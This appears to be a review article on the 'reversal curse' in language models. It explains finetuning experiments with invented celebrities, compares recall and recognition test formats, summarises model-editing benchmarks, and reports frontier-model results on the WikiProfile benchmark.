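# Recognising and recalling reversed facts in language models

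## Learning a fact in one direction, and the ways of testing it

A language model that learns "A is B" from its training text can usually produce B when asked about A, but often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and provided the experiment that much later work builds on. A model that fails in this way can often still pick A from a short list of candidates, and researchers disagree about what this means.

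One sentence in the training data is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which describes a fictitious person and work. The trained direction runs from the entity that comes first in the training text to the one that comes second, here from the name to the description. The reversed direction runs from the description to the name. A model that has learned this sentence shows the reversal curse if it cannot produce the name when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

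### Facts in the parameters and facts in the prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the probability it computes for every possible next token. A fact in its answer can come from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, or from the prompt, the text that a user supplies with the question. A fact in the prompt is available in full when the model answers, as in an open-book exam. Answering from the parameters is more like taking a closed-book exam, because only the original sentence's effect on those numbers remains.

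The reversal curse concerns facts stored in a model's parameters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats answering a reversed question when the prompt restates the fact as a different problem from answering it when the model must retrieve the fact from training. (Masked diffusion models fill in blanked-out words in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right.) Step-by-step reasoning helps a model to work with evidence it already has, but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve the evidence in the first place.

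Why does learning one order leave the other unlearned? A left-to-right model splits the probability of a text into one factor per token, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Training adjusts the parameters to raise these factors for the text being trained on. In the example, "Daphne Barrington is the director of" precedes the title, so the model gets better at predicting the title from the name. When the model has to predict "Daphne" and "Barrington", the description has not yet appeared, so it can learn only that such a name may open a sentence. The sentence therefore trains the model to predict B from A, but never A from B. Bayes' rule, which converts one conditional probability into the other, does not help, because the reversed question is a different string of words and the model estimates its continuation separately.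 Jeon and colleagues prove for a one-layer model that such a sentence does not update the weights needed to answer a reversed query, and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, find that reversal requires training in which the model has to predict A.

### The finetuning experiment of 2023

A model might still generalise from "A is B" to "B is A", because people vary the order of their sentences. A body of text that contains one of these sentences is therefore more likely to contain the other. A model that had picked up this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after learning the original.

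Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, with each description intended to fit only one person. Thirty facts always appeared name-first ("[Name] is [Description]"). Thirty others always appeared description-first ("[Description] is [Name]"), as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. Another thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that order can vary. The team finetuned (trained further) GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, on the resulting 3,600 short documents.

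They then prompted the models with phrasings not used in training and counted only exact matches as correct. After description-first training, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of the prompts in the trained direction. After name-first training, it gave the right description for 50.0%. In the reversed direction, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a two-word name. Answer length doesn't explain the 0.0%, because the answer there was a name. Random guessing among thirty names would score 3.3%.

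Nothing the team tried removed the effect. Accuracy on reversed facts stayed near zero when they changed the learning rate or batch size, used smaller GPT-3 models or Meta's Llama-7b, or trained on a larger set of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each. In a separate experiment, they wrote the training data as instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. Llama models scored above 80% when the question came first in the instruction and below 7% when the answer came first.

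Berglund and colleagues noted two limits on what this proves. The first is that a training set-up they had not tried might work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since reported one that partly does, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about any relation, and a model with one billion parameters went from near zero to about 50% on reversals. The second limit matters more for what follows. Models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it when prompted.

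### The same facts in the prompt

For comparison, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models without the finetuning a prompt containing the fact, followed by the reversed question. Each prompt began with three worked examples of the same task. In the running example, then came the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the question of who directed "A Journey Through Time", and the opening words of an answer. Accuracy was 100% at all four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, except that the smallest model scored 96.67% on description-first facts.

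So the models can reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, but this test is easy. The prompt contains only a few names, and the right one is in the sentence just before the question, so a model could do well by copying it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with the same data and a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They put the whole training set into the prompt, so the model had to find the right sentence among many similar ones, and it still got nearly all the reversals right. After finetuning on the data, the same model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected by chance, since the test compared the right name with three wrong ones. The finetuned model consistently preferred wrong names that it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question.

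Very small models are an exception. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gives models in the style of GPT-2 (OpenAI's model of 2019) a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John", tests the relation in the other direction, and reports that the models can favour a wrong name even with the fact in the prompt. The ability to reverse a fact given in the prompt therefore comes with scale and training, although every GPT-3 model in the 2023 experiment already had it.

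For facts stored in the parameters, the curse was still near-total in finetuning experiments of 2026. Jeon and colleagues report that Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 81.3–100% in the trained direction and 0–3% in the reversed one. The curse was much milder in large commercial models on facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in the reversed order. This gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when the model could generate intermediate text ("thinking") before its answer.

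### What counts as a valid reversal

The shorthand "A is B, therefore B is A" can mislead because, as Jeon and colleagues point out in an appendix, swapping the two entities does not always produce a true or even sensible statement. They write the learned fact as A R B, where R is the relation, and the reversed fact as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. A model fails at reversal only if R⁻¹ holds and the model cannot use it to get from B to A.

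Reversing a fact often requires changing the relation word. "Alice's husband is Bob" reverses to "Bob's wife is Alice", an example that Ma and colleagues use, and "the cup is on the table" reverses to "the table is under the cup". In the running example, swapping the name and the description is enough, because the description picks out exactly one person and "is" expresses identity. The swap fails for "Daphne Barrington is a director", because the question "Who is a director?" does not call for her name in particular. A model that reversed every sentence of this kind would make a different error, which Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal.

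Ma and colleagues define the forward relation as a one-to-one mapping from a set of entities a₁, …, a_N to a set b₁, …, b_N, and the reversed task as computing its inverse. Real relations are often not one-to-one. A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children, so a model that names a sibling of the expected child is not wrong. For this reason, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each such question about real families ten times and counted a success if it named the expected child at least once.

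If a reversed question has several right answers, a grader that has only one of them will mark some correct replies as wrong. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if the other options are false. A careless choice of relations could therefore produce low scores without options and high scores with them, a gap unrelated to how models store facts. Descriptions that fit only one person, as in the 2023 data, reduce this risk. Calderon and colleagues reduce it by discarding facts whose questions have more than one answer according to a web search check.

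### Five test formats

The formats below are all ways of asking the reversed question about Daphne Barrington. They differ in whether her name is in the prompt and how well a model can do by guessing.

| Format | Reversed test on the running example | Is the name in the prompt? | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is called …" | No | No fixed level; 3.3% for a guess among 30 known names |
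| Open question | "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" | No | As for completion |
| Multiple choice | The same question, followed by four names | Yes, with three wrong names | 25% |
| Yes/no verification | "Is Daphne Barrington the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" | Yes | 50%, if half of the pairs are false |
| Likelihood scoring | The completion prompt; the tester compares the probabilities of four names | No | 25% |

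Completion and open questions both test free recall, because the model has to produce the name without being shown any candidates. Completion stays close to the form of the training text and suits models not trained in conversation. Open questions require a model that follows instructions, and the reply may run to several sentences, so the scoring has to be looser than an exact match. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, measure how many words of the correct answer occur in the reply. Calderon and colleagues have another language model grade the reply.

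Multiple choice and yes/no verification test whether a model can recognise the right answer when it is given. Multiple-choice scores depend a good deal on the wrong options, or distractors. A model that can rule out two of three distractors on other grounds will score 50% by guessing between the two remaining options, without knowing the answer. Lin and colleagues draw their distractors at random from the same subset as the fact, so all four names come from the finetuning data and from sentences with the same order. Calderon and colleagues match theirs by type and theme, and shuffle the options so that each position holds the right answer equally often.

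Yes/no verification offers nothing to compare, and a model with a habit of agreeing will get every true pair right. The test is informative only together with false pairs, such as another celebrity's name with the same description. (Calderon and colleagues use the word "verification" for multiple choice, which is a different test.)

Likelihood scoring sits between the two groups. There is a closed set of candidates, as in multiple choice, but the model never receives them as text. For each candidate c the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to it as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest:

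c* = argmax over c of P(c | prompt) / N(c)

N(c) is a correction, such as the number of tokens in c, that keeps long names from being at a disadvantage. Berglund and colleagues also compared likelihoods, and found the right name no more probable than a random one. In the literature, a "multiple choice" score can come from either likelihood scoring or a prompt that lists the options, and the two tests can give very different results for reversed facts. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) uses "multiple choice" for likelihood scoring and "fast multiple choice" for the version with the options listed in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also describe their scoring as multiple-choice, although they keep the options out of the prompt.

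Lin and colleagues trained a chat model, LLaMA2-13B-chat, on the name-first and description-first sentences from 2023. When they asked it who directed "A Journey Through Time" without giving answer choices, it named Cora Bellingham, another of the invented celebrities. When they offered four names, including Bellingham's, it correctly chose Daphne Barrington. The model had a one in four chance of guessing correctly, so a single item could be luck. But if models do this reliably, what does success on the recognition formats show when free recall fails?

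Calderon and colleagues take the reversed fact to be stored in the model's parameters but inaccessible through an open question. However, choosing among four names may require only a much weaker signal that the name and title have occurred together, without any recall of how they are related. Or, as Lin and colleagues propose, the options may let the model work in the trained direction by recalling what it learned about each name and picking the one whose description matches the question.

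## Reversed questions about fictional facts, with and without answer options

Lin and colleagues asked each of six chat models both open and four-option questions about the invented celebrities. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three are from Meta's LLaMA family, two are Vicuna models (LLaMA finetuned on conversations), and one is from Mistral.

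The team trained every model on the name-first and description-first facts from 2023 together, for three epochs (passes through the data), and repeated the training with three random seeds. The test had 480 open questions and 3,600 multiple-choice questions. Some asked for the description given the name, and others asked for the name given the description. A description-to-name question is reversed for a name-first fact but follows the training order for a description-first fact.

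The open score measures word overlap with the right answer, and a multiple-choice reply counts as correct if it contains the right option. These are the average scores, in per cent, on description-to-name questions:

| Model | Name-first facts, open | Name-first facts, four options | Description-first facts, open | Description-first facts, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.3 | 64.8 | 93.6 | 26.8 |
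| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 2.2 | 70.3 | 91.0 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 2.7 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 0.3 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 28.8 |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 3.9 | 72.3 | 93.6 | 24.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.6 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 22.3 |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked it from four options in 64.8–78.3% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. If a model recognises the name in a share k of the questions and guesses at random in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the models recognised the name in 53–71% of the questions.

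When the models were given answer options, the reversed direction was no harder than the trained one. They scored 65.3–74.7% when picking the description that matched a name, and five of the six did slightly better when picking the name that matched a description. Their open answers in the trained direction scored 91.5–97.4%, so they missed many multiple-choice questions about facts they could recite. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because open answers were scored by word overlap and multiple-choice answers by the share that were correct.

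Limiting the answer to a fixed set of candidates may not be enough to produce this result. Finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero when Lampinen and colleagues used likelihood scoring, which compares candidate names without putting them in the prompt. The two studies used different models and training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can use the names only if they are in the prompt.

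### Recall without recognition

The results for description-first facts are stranger. Asked an open question in the trained direction, the models gave the right name 84.6–94.2% of the time, measured by word overlap. When the same question came with four names to choose from, they scored 22.3–31.4%, close to chance. They also scored close to chance when choosing a description for a given name (24.2–28.2%), but in that direction they did poorly without options too (4.9–11.1%).

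A model can recall a name without recognising it in a list, which would be surprising in an exam candidate. When asked openly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", finetuned LLaMA2-13B-chat correctly answered "Uriah Hawthorne". Given his name and three others, it chose Leona Hargrove. When asked what it could say about Uriah Hawthorne, it described him as a meteorologist who had predicted the Great Storm of 2059. Adding answer options can therefore make a model miss a fact it is able to recall, so a low multiple-choice score alone doesn't prove that the model failed to learn something.

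The name-first results are evidence that finetuning did not damage the models' general ability to handle multiple-choice questions, since they come from the same finetuned models and question format. Lin and colleagues also ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, on seven models before and after finetuning. Scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.5 percentage points. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did not help either, leaving accuracy on description-first facts at 23.0–28.5%.

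The pattern also holds for larger models. LLaMA2-70B-chat and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct scored 97.5% and 95.8% on open description-to-name questions about description-first facts, but 27.0% and 26.7% with options. For name-first facts, they scored 0.0% and 3.3% on the open questions and 66.1% and 65.7% with options. The team lacked the resources to tune the training of these two models and reused the settings from the smaller ones, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat. This is unlikely to explain the gap of about 70 points between open questions and questions with options for description-first facts.

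Another appendix uses books instead of people. The team had GPT-4 invent titles and plots, paired them at random, and wrote each pair into template sentences, with the title first for 30 books and the plot first for another 30. In one title-first sentence, the book "Nebular Deceit" recounts the inauguration of the first president of a Mars colony. The team tested five of the six models. In multiple choice, these models could use only the facts they had learned title-first, and they scored slightly lower on those than on the name-first celebrities. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the templates' stilted sentences.

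### A bias towards starting from the name

To explain both patterns, Lin and colleagues propose a "thinking bias", in which models begin recalling a biographical fact from a name in the prompt, even when the question is built around a description. On this account, name-first training lets the model get from the name to the description, so it can answer questions in either direction if the prompt contains a name. After description-first training, the model can't recall the description from the name. It can still answer an open question that gives only the description, because with no name in the prompt it recalls the answer in the trained direction. Adding four names as answer options makes it start from a name instead, and recall fails.

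The first piece of evidence comes from asking the models to recall the most relevant fact before choosing an option, in the form "Based on the fact that …, I choose …". The team tested four of the finetuned models this way and counted how often the recalled fact had a name as its subject. They also tested the original chat models, without finetuning, on 149 real celebrities whom those models could identify from a description.

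| Facts | Question gives the name | Question gives the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name-first, fictional | 100% | 82.1–97.4% |
| Description-first, fictional | 90.1–99.1% | 70.5–89.0% |
| Real celebrities | 96.8–99.8% | 90.9–98.0% |

The left-hand column is unsurprising, because a question about a named person is likely to prompt a sentence about that person. The right-hand column matters more, because at least 70% of the recalled sentences began with a name even when the models had only seen the fact with the description first and the question contained the description.

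In one example, finetuned LLaMA2-13B-chat was asked which of four people composed "Abyssal Melodies". It wrote that Xavier Pendleton was "the ingenious composer of the world's first underwater symphony" and chose him. The right answer was Uriah Hawthorne, option A. The model's sentence reads like a recalled fact, but the training data don't contain it. The model seems to have first picked one of the names offered, then attached the description from the question to it.

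This response also shows a weakness in the measure, since a model may not write words in the order it retrieved them. A model that had already retrieved a name in some other way might still write it first because English sentences about people usually start with the name. Counting subjects therefore cannot distinguish this model from one that starts its recall from the name.

Accuracy under these prompts fits the hypothesis less neatly than the word counts do. The following ranges cover the four models in this experiment.

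| Question | Without the recall step | With the recall step |
|---|---|---|
| Name-first facts, pick the description | 65.3–67.7% | 78.8–97.3% |
| Name-first facts, pick the name | 64.8–72.3% | 33.0–60.2% |
| Description-first facts, pick the description | 25.5–28.2% | 19.3–30.1% |
| Description-first facts, pick the name | 24.8–28.8% | 27.7–47.8% |

Lin and colleagues point out that the models still do better on name-first facts, but on description-to-name questions the lead shrinks from 38–48 points to 5–14. Writing the fact down first made the models worse at recognising the names they had learned name-first. This is probably because the question offers four names and the model writes only one sentence, so it must choose a name before recalling any of the descriptions. If the name is wrong, the model can complete the sentence with the description in the question, as it did for Xavier Pendleton.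 When the question gives just one name, the model doesn't have to choose, and writing the fact down helps a great deal.

For description-first facts, three of the four models improved to between 42% and 48%, so they could use some of this knowledge when shown answer options, though far less than without them. The improvement does not track the share of sentences that began with a description. LLaMA2-13B-chat began with a description least often, in 11% of cases, and reached 44.0%, while Vicuna-13B did so in about 21% and stayed at 27.7%.

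### Which words the chosen option depends on

The second piece of evidence looks inside the models. In a transformer, the architecture behind all these models, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions, and an attention weight sets how much it takes from each. Several attention heads do this in parallel in every layer. Lin and colleagues use a saliency score to estimate how much the model's answer depends on each of these links. For the link from one token to another, the score in a given layer is

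saliency = | sum over heads of (attention weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight) |

The loss measures the model's prediction error, and the gradient is the rate at which this error would change if the attention weight changed. A link gets a high score if its weight is large and the error is sensitive to that weight.

The team instructed the models to reply with the option letter straight away, so that the model would make its choice at the last position in the prompt. For each name and each description, they averaged the saliency of the links from all its tokens to that position. They then compared the average for names with the average for descriptions, using the highest of each when a question contained several. They ran this on LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA2-13B-chat, with 5,900 examples about real celebrities for the original models and 2,400 about fictional ones for the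 finetuned models.

In the middle and later layers, names had much higher saliency scores than descriptions, whether the names appeared as options near the end of the prompt or earlier, in the question. In the finetuned models, descriptions sometimes scored higher in the first few layers, but names soon passed them. For description-first facts, saliency shifted heavily to the names when the question was multiple-choice and listed them as options, compared with an open question.

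Much of this pattern would be expected however models choose, because a model has to read the names to pick one when the options are names. Comparing the highest score among four names with the score of a single description also favours names, although averaging over the four names gave a similar but weaker pattern. The question that gives one name and offers four descriptions is more informative, and the name still had the higher score there. Even in that case, averaging over tokens may lower the scores of descriptions, since a long description contains many words such as "the" and "of" that carry little information. Most importantly, saliency measures which words in the prompt affect the answer, not what the model retrieved from its parameters or in which direction.

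The strongest support for the hypothesis is therefore still the accuracy pattern it was proposed to explain. Whether a model can use a fact in multiple choice depends on training order, for questions in both directions. A preference for starting from names would produce this pattern.

### Where the bias might come from

If names tend to come first in the text that models learn from, starting from the name would work well for most facts. Lin and colleagues sampled 16,400 articles from English Wikipedia and extracted 101,584 sentences containing a person's name. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct judged the name to be part of the grammatical subject in 76.9% of the valid sentences, and human checks agreed with the model on 94.4% of a sample of 500. Sentences with "he" or "she" as the subject did not count towards the 76.9%, so the figure understates the preference for people as subjects.

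This makes it plausible that the bias comes from pretraining, but does not demonstrate it. Lin and his co-workers would need to train models from scratch on differently balanced text, or have full access to existing models' training data, to measure how much this imbalance contributes. The results for books suggest that the bias, if it exists, applies to titles as well as people.

Length is another possible cause. Names are much shorter than descriptions, and a short string might be easier to use as a starting point for recall. The team tested this with long names such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third", which averaged 21.8 tokens, against 19.2 for the descriptions. Two LLaMA2 models trained name-first on these picked the right name in 51.7% and 57.2% of cases. After description-first training, the figures were 28.2% and 23.0%. The long names lowered the scores,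 but the difference between the two orders remained.

### Attempts to train the bias away

Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so the team trained on the description-first facts for 20 epochs instead of 3. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed around chance. Because this run contained no name-first facts, the result also rules out interference between the two groups of facts in the main experiment.

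They then trained the models on a second group of invented celebrities, again putting each description before the name, and on multiple-choice questions about this group with the correct answers. In one version the questions were part of the original training data, and in another they came in a separate round of finetuning afterwards. Some of the added answers also stated the recalled fact before the choice. The models got better at new questions about the second group that had different wording and options. They stayed near chance on the original group, for which they had seen no such questions. The extra questions had apparently taught them about particular people rather than how to use description-first facts in general.

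As a more drastic remedy, the team changed the training objective. They let two LLaMA2 models attend to words on both sides of a gap and trained them to fill in blanked-out tokens, a method that earlier work had used against the reversal curse. For name-first facts, free recall in the reversed direction rose from 0.3% to 92.1% in the 7B model and from 2.2% to 87.9% in the 13B model. But multiple-choice accuracy on the same description-to-name questions fell from 64.8% to 55.2% in the 7B model and from 70.3% to 51.5% in the 13B model.

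The method helped far less with description-first facts. Given a name, the 7B model still produced the right description only 5.3% of the time, and the 13B model 25.7%. When picking the right name from four, they scored 24.5% and 33.2%. The hypothesis predicts these low multiple-choice scores, because a model that starts from the names cannot do well if it fails to recall the descriptions from them. Two models are too few to establish the link, but a remedy that made this recall reliable would be a good test of it.

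### Yes/no questions about edited facts

Reversed yes/no questions come from research on model editing, the attempt to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark of false facts to insert, such as "Paris is the capital of England". After this edit, a model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England". In the reversed direction, it should answer "Paris" when asked the open question of what the capital of England is, and "yes" when asked whether the capital of England is Paris.

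The benchmark has 4,694 edits with both kinds of reversed question. Another 3,184 have only the yes/no question, because their reversed open question has several right answers: Kafka wrote more than one book. The team applied nine editing methods to language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The newest is Qwen-3 8B, from 2025, for which they report these scores on the 4,694 edits:

| Method | How it makes the edit | Trained direction | Reversed, open | Reversed, "yes" |
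|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | Finetunes one layer | 95.88% | 0.31% | 11.69% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to compute the weight change | 85.91% | 0.55% | 7.92% |
| ROME | Writes the fact into a chosen layer | 98.12% | 0.26% | 35.72% |
| MEMIT | Spreads the change over several layers | 96.95% | 0.22% | 30.55% |
| RECT | Limits the size of the weight changes | 98.66% | 0.29% | 37.88% |
| WISE | Stores the edit in an added memory | 98.91% | 8.96% | 42.03% |
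| IKE | Puts the fact and similar examples in the prompt | 97.66% | 48.17% | 74.21% |

With Qwen-3 8B, the methods that change the model's existing weights left free recall in the reversed direction below 1%. Finetuning on the fictional celebrities gave similarly low scores, between 0.3% and 3.9%. Yet after edits with ROME, MEMIT or RECT, the model answered "yes" to about a third of the reversed yes/no questions. LLaMA-3 8B behaved similarly. After an edit with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect the model's other knowledge, it completed 98.45% of the facts in the trained direction, answered 0.88% of the reversed open questions correctly and answered "yes" to 30.24% of the yes/no questions.

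The scoring does not support reading this as a weaker form of the multiple-choice result. "Yes" is the right answer to every question, and there are no false pairs, such as England and Madrid, to show whether an edit merely made the model more likely to say "yes". Xu and colleagues also removed every edit that the original model already accepted, so its score was zero by construction and any disturbance to its answers can only raise it. The low "yes" rates for FT and MEND show that editing does not always cause a general shift towards "yes", but they don't rule one out for ROME or RECT.

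A "no" may also mean that the model relied on the old fact, not that it failed to recognise the new one. An invented celebrity has no earlier biography, but the capital of England was London before the edit, and the model still has that fact. The results for IKE suggest that this happens often. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, which should make the reversed open question easy, but only nearly half of LLaMA-3 8B's first 1,000 answers reflected the edit, and most of the rest gave the original fact. The probabilities support this too, since after most edits to LLaMA-3 8B's weights, the new answer to the reversed open question was no more likely than before, and the old answer remained far more likely.

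The 3,184 edits without an open question avoid some of this competition, since Kafka can have written both "The Trial" and another book. Seven of the nine methods scored 2 to 10 points higher on these edits with LLaMA-3 8B, but eight scored lower with GPT-2 XL, the oldest model. The two sets of edits use different relations, so the effect of the old facts remains unclear. Xu and colleagues also edited the definitions of 902 concepts and asked yes/no questions about them in reverse. The rate of "yes" answers ranged from 4.8% to 41.4%, again without false pairs for comparison.

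These experiments show only that an edit in one direction changes some yes/no answers in the other direction, while leaving answers to open-ended questions almost unchanged. Testing whether the model recognises the new pair or has become less sure of the old one would require a set of matched false questions.

Several later studies measure only whether a model can produce the reversed answer. Coda-Forno and colleagues do this, as does *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for edited facts. Its only judgement question about identity asks whether two descriptions refer to the same entity. There is no known multiple-choice replication on fictional facts with models from 2025 or 2026, and no known yes/no test of the invented celebrities. The evidence for recall without recognition therefore comes from LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral models of 2023–24. For current frontier models, the multiple-choice evidence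 comes from real facts, where Calderon and colleagues find reversed questions no harder than direct ones.

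## Reversed questions about real facts in frontier models

A finetuned model learns about the invented celebrities only from sentences whose order the experimenters chose. It learns real facts from a huge body of text that nobody has sorted by order, and often from many documents. To measure how well models recall and recognise real facts, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and their variants) and Google (Gemini and Gemma 3), the smallest of which has one billion parameters. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

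### Ten questions about each fact

A fact in WikiProfile links two entities from a Wikipedia article. The direct question asks for the entity that appears later in the article (the object), and the reversed question asks for the one that appears earlier (the subject). For example, the opening of the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, later.

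| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The opening of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | Nearly the same text, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Which bassist started Love and Money with three ex-members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question | "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" | Love and Money |
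| Direct, four options | The direct question with Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed, four options | The reversed question with Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue | Love and Money |

Each of the last four rows stands for two questions, one close to the article's wording and one in a conversational style, which brings the total to ten.

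Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and distractors from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. The team instructed Gemini to reject some facts whose relations are not one-to-one, such as Cumulus Media's ownership of a radio station, because the company owns many. In other cases, Gemini could keep the question by adding a detail from the article. For example, several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a reversed question about one of them also names its director.

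A later check removed 31.5% of the remaining facts because the direct and reversed questions did not form a proper pair, or because either question was trivial or had an answer that would change over time. A web search for alternative answers to the reversed questions then removed another 13.1%. Finally, the team manually reviewed 237 facts for which each of four frontier models had failed at least one question, and found 43 faulty.

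### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Each model answered every question eight times, with enough randomness in the sampling for its answers to vary. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the open answers. The grade of a question q is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

This leaves out answers that were partly right or that the grader could not judge. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 4,160 responses and agreed with the first grader on 98.2% of them.

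Calderon and colleagues define encoding and knowledge in terms of these grades. Let E be the two encoding tasks for a fact (completion and the contextual question), and Q its four open questions, two in each direction. Then:

- a model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E;
- a model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

The first definition is lenient because one successful reproduction is evidence that the model has stored something. The second is strict because someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is asked. The encoding tasks allow no thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts.

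To compare the two directions, the team counts a fact as recalled in a given direction only if both phrasings of that question pass the 0.5 mark. The same rule applies to multiple choice, where the model replies with a letter. The phrasing seems to matter little, since none of the team's 104 comparisons between the two styles, including the multiple-choice versions, showed a significant difference.

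### Recall in the two directions

By these definitions, the strongest models encode almost every fact in the benchmark but recall far fewer. The table covers eight of the thirteen models, all run without thinking. The last column is the middle one divided by the first.

| Model | Encodes | Encodes and knows | Share of encoded facts that it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% |
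| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 49% |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma3-4b | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |

Some of this shortfall comes from reversed questions. Twelve of the thirteen models, all except Gemini-2.5-Flash, did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

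GPT-5's nine-point gap is a net figure, because the model recalled some facts only in reverse. It recalled about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions. Subtracting this from the two recall rates gives about 18% that it recalled only when asked directly, in the order of the article, and 9% that it recalled only in reverse. It recalled the remaining 8% in neither direction. These shares are approximate because the calculations excluded slightly different facts.

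An analysis of errors shows the same mixture. Of the facts that the larger models got wrong in at least one direction, they missed 40–50% only on the reversed questions, 15–30% in both directions, and the remaining 20–45% only on the direct questions. Small models mostly failed in both directions.

Some direct questions are harder than their reversals. In one pair from the team's instructions, the direct question asks what batting average won the baseball player Carl Furillo a title, and the reversed question asks who won the 1953 title with an average of .344. A model trained on a little text about 1950s baseball has a fair chance of naming Furillo but is unlikely to guess .344.

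### Recognition in the two directions

When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. Nine of the thirteen models did better on reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Like the free-recall results, these cover only encoded facts and answers given without thinking. The multiple-choice rates of individual models appear only in the study's charts.

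In their August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues write that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". They argue that a model with no link from the object back to the subject should do badly on reversed questions in any format. The models do badly only when they have to produce the answer, so the team concludes that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

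This conclusion goes further than Lin and colleagues' account of the invented celebrities, which requires only a link from the name to the description. It is also based on facts that differ from the invented ones in important ways.

### Evidence of storage in one direction only

In both encoding tasks, the model must supply the object. If it supplies "Bobby Paterson" after reading about Love and Money, its parameters encode a link from the band to the bassist. Neither task tests whether they also encode a link from the bassist to the band. The team made no reversed version of the contextual question because the surrounding text would often contain the answer, frequently as the page title. A fair version would need a different text that introduces Paterson first and stops just before the band's name.

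This limits what the free-recall results can show. Suppose a model has learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but can only go from the description to the name. It would pass an encoding task that asks for the name and fail the question about what Hawthorne composed. WikiProfile would classify the fact as encoded but not recalled, even if the model's parameters contained nothing that leads from Hawthorne to his composition. Free recall therefore can't distinguish a fact stored in one direction from a fact stored in both but accessible in only one. The argument for storage in both directions depends on the multiple-choice results.

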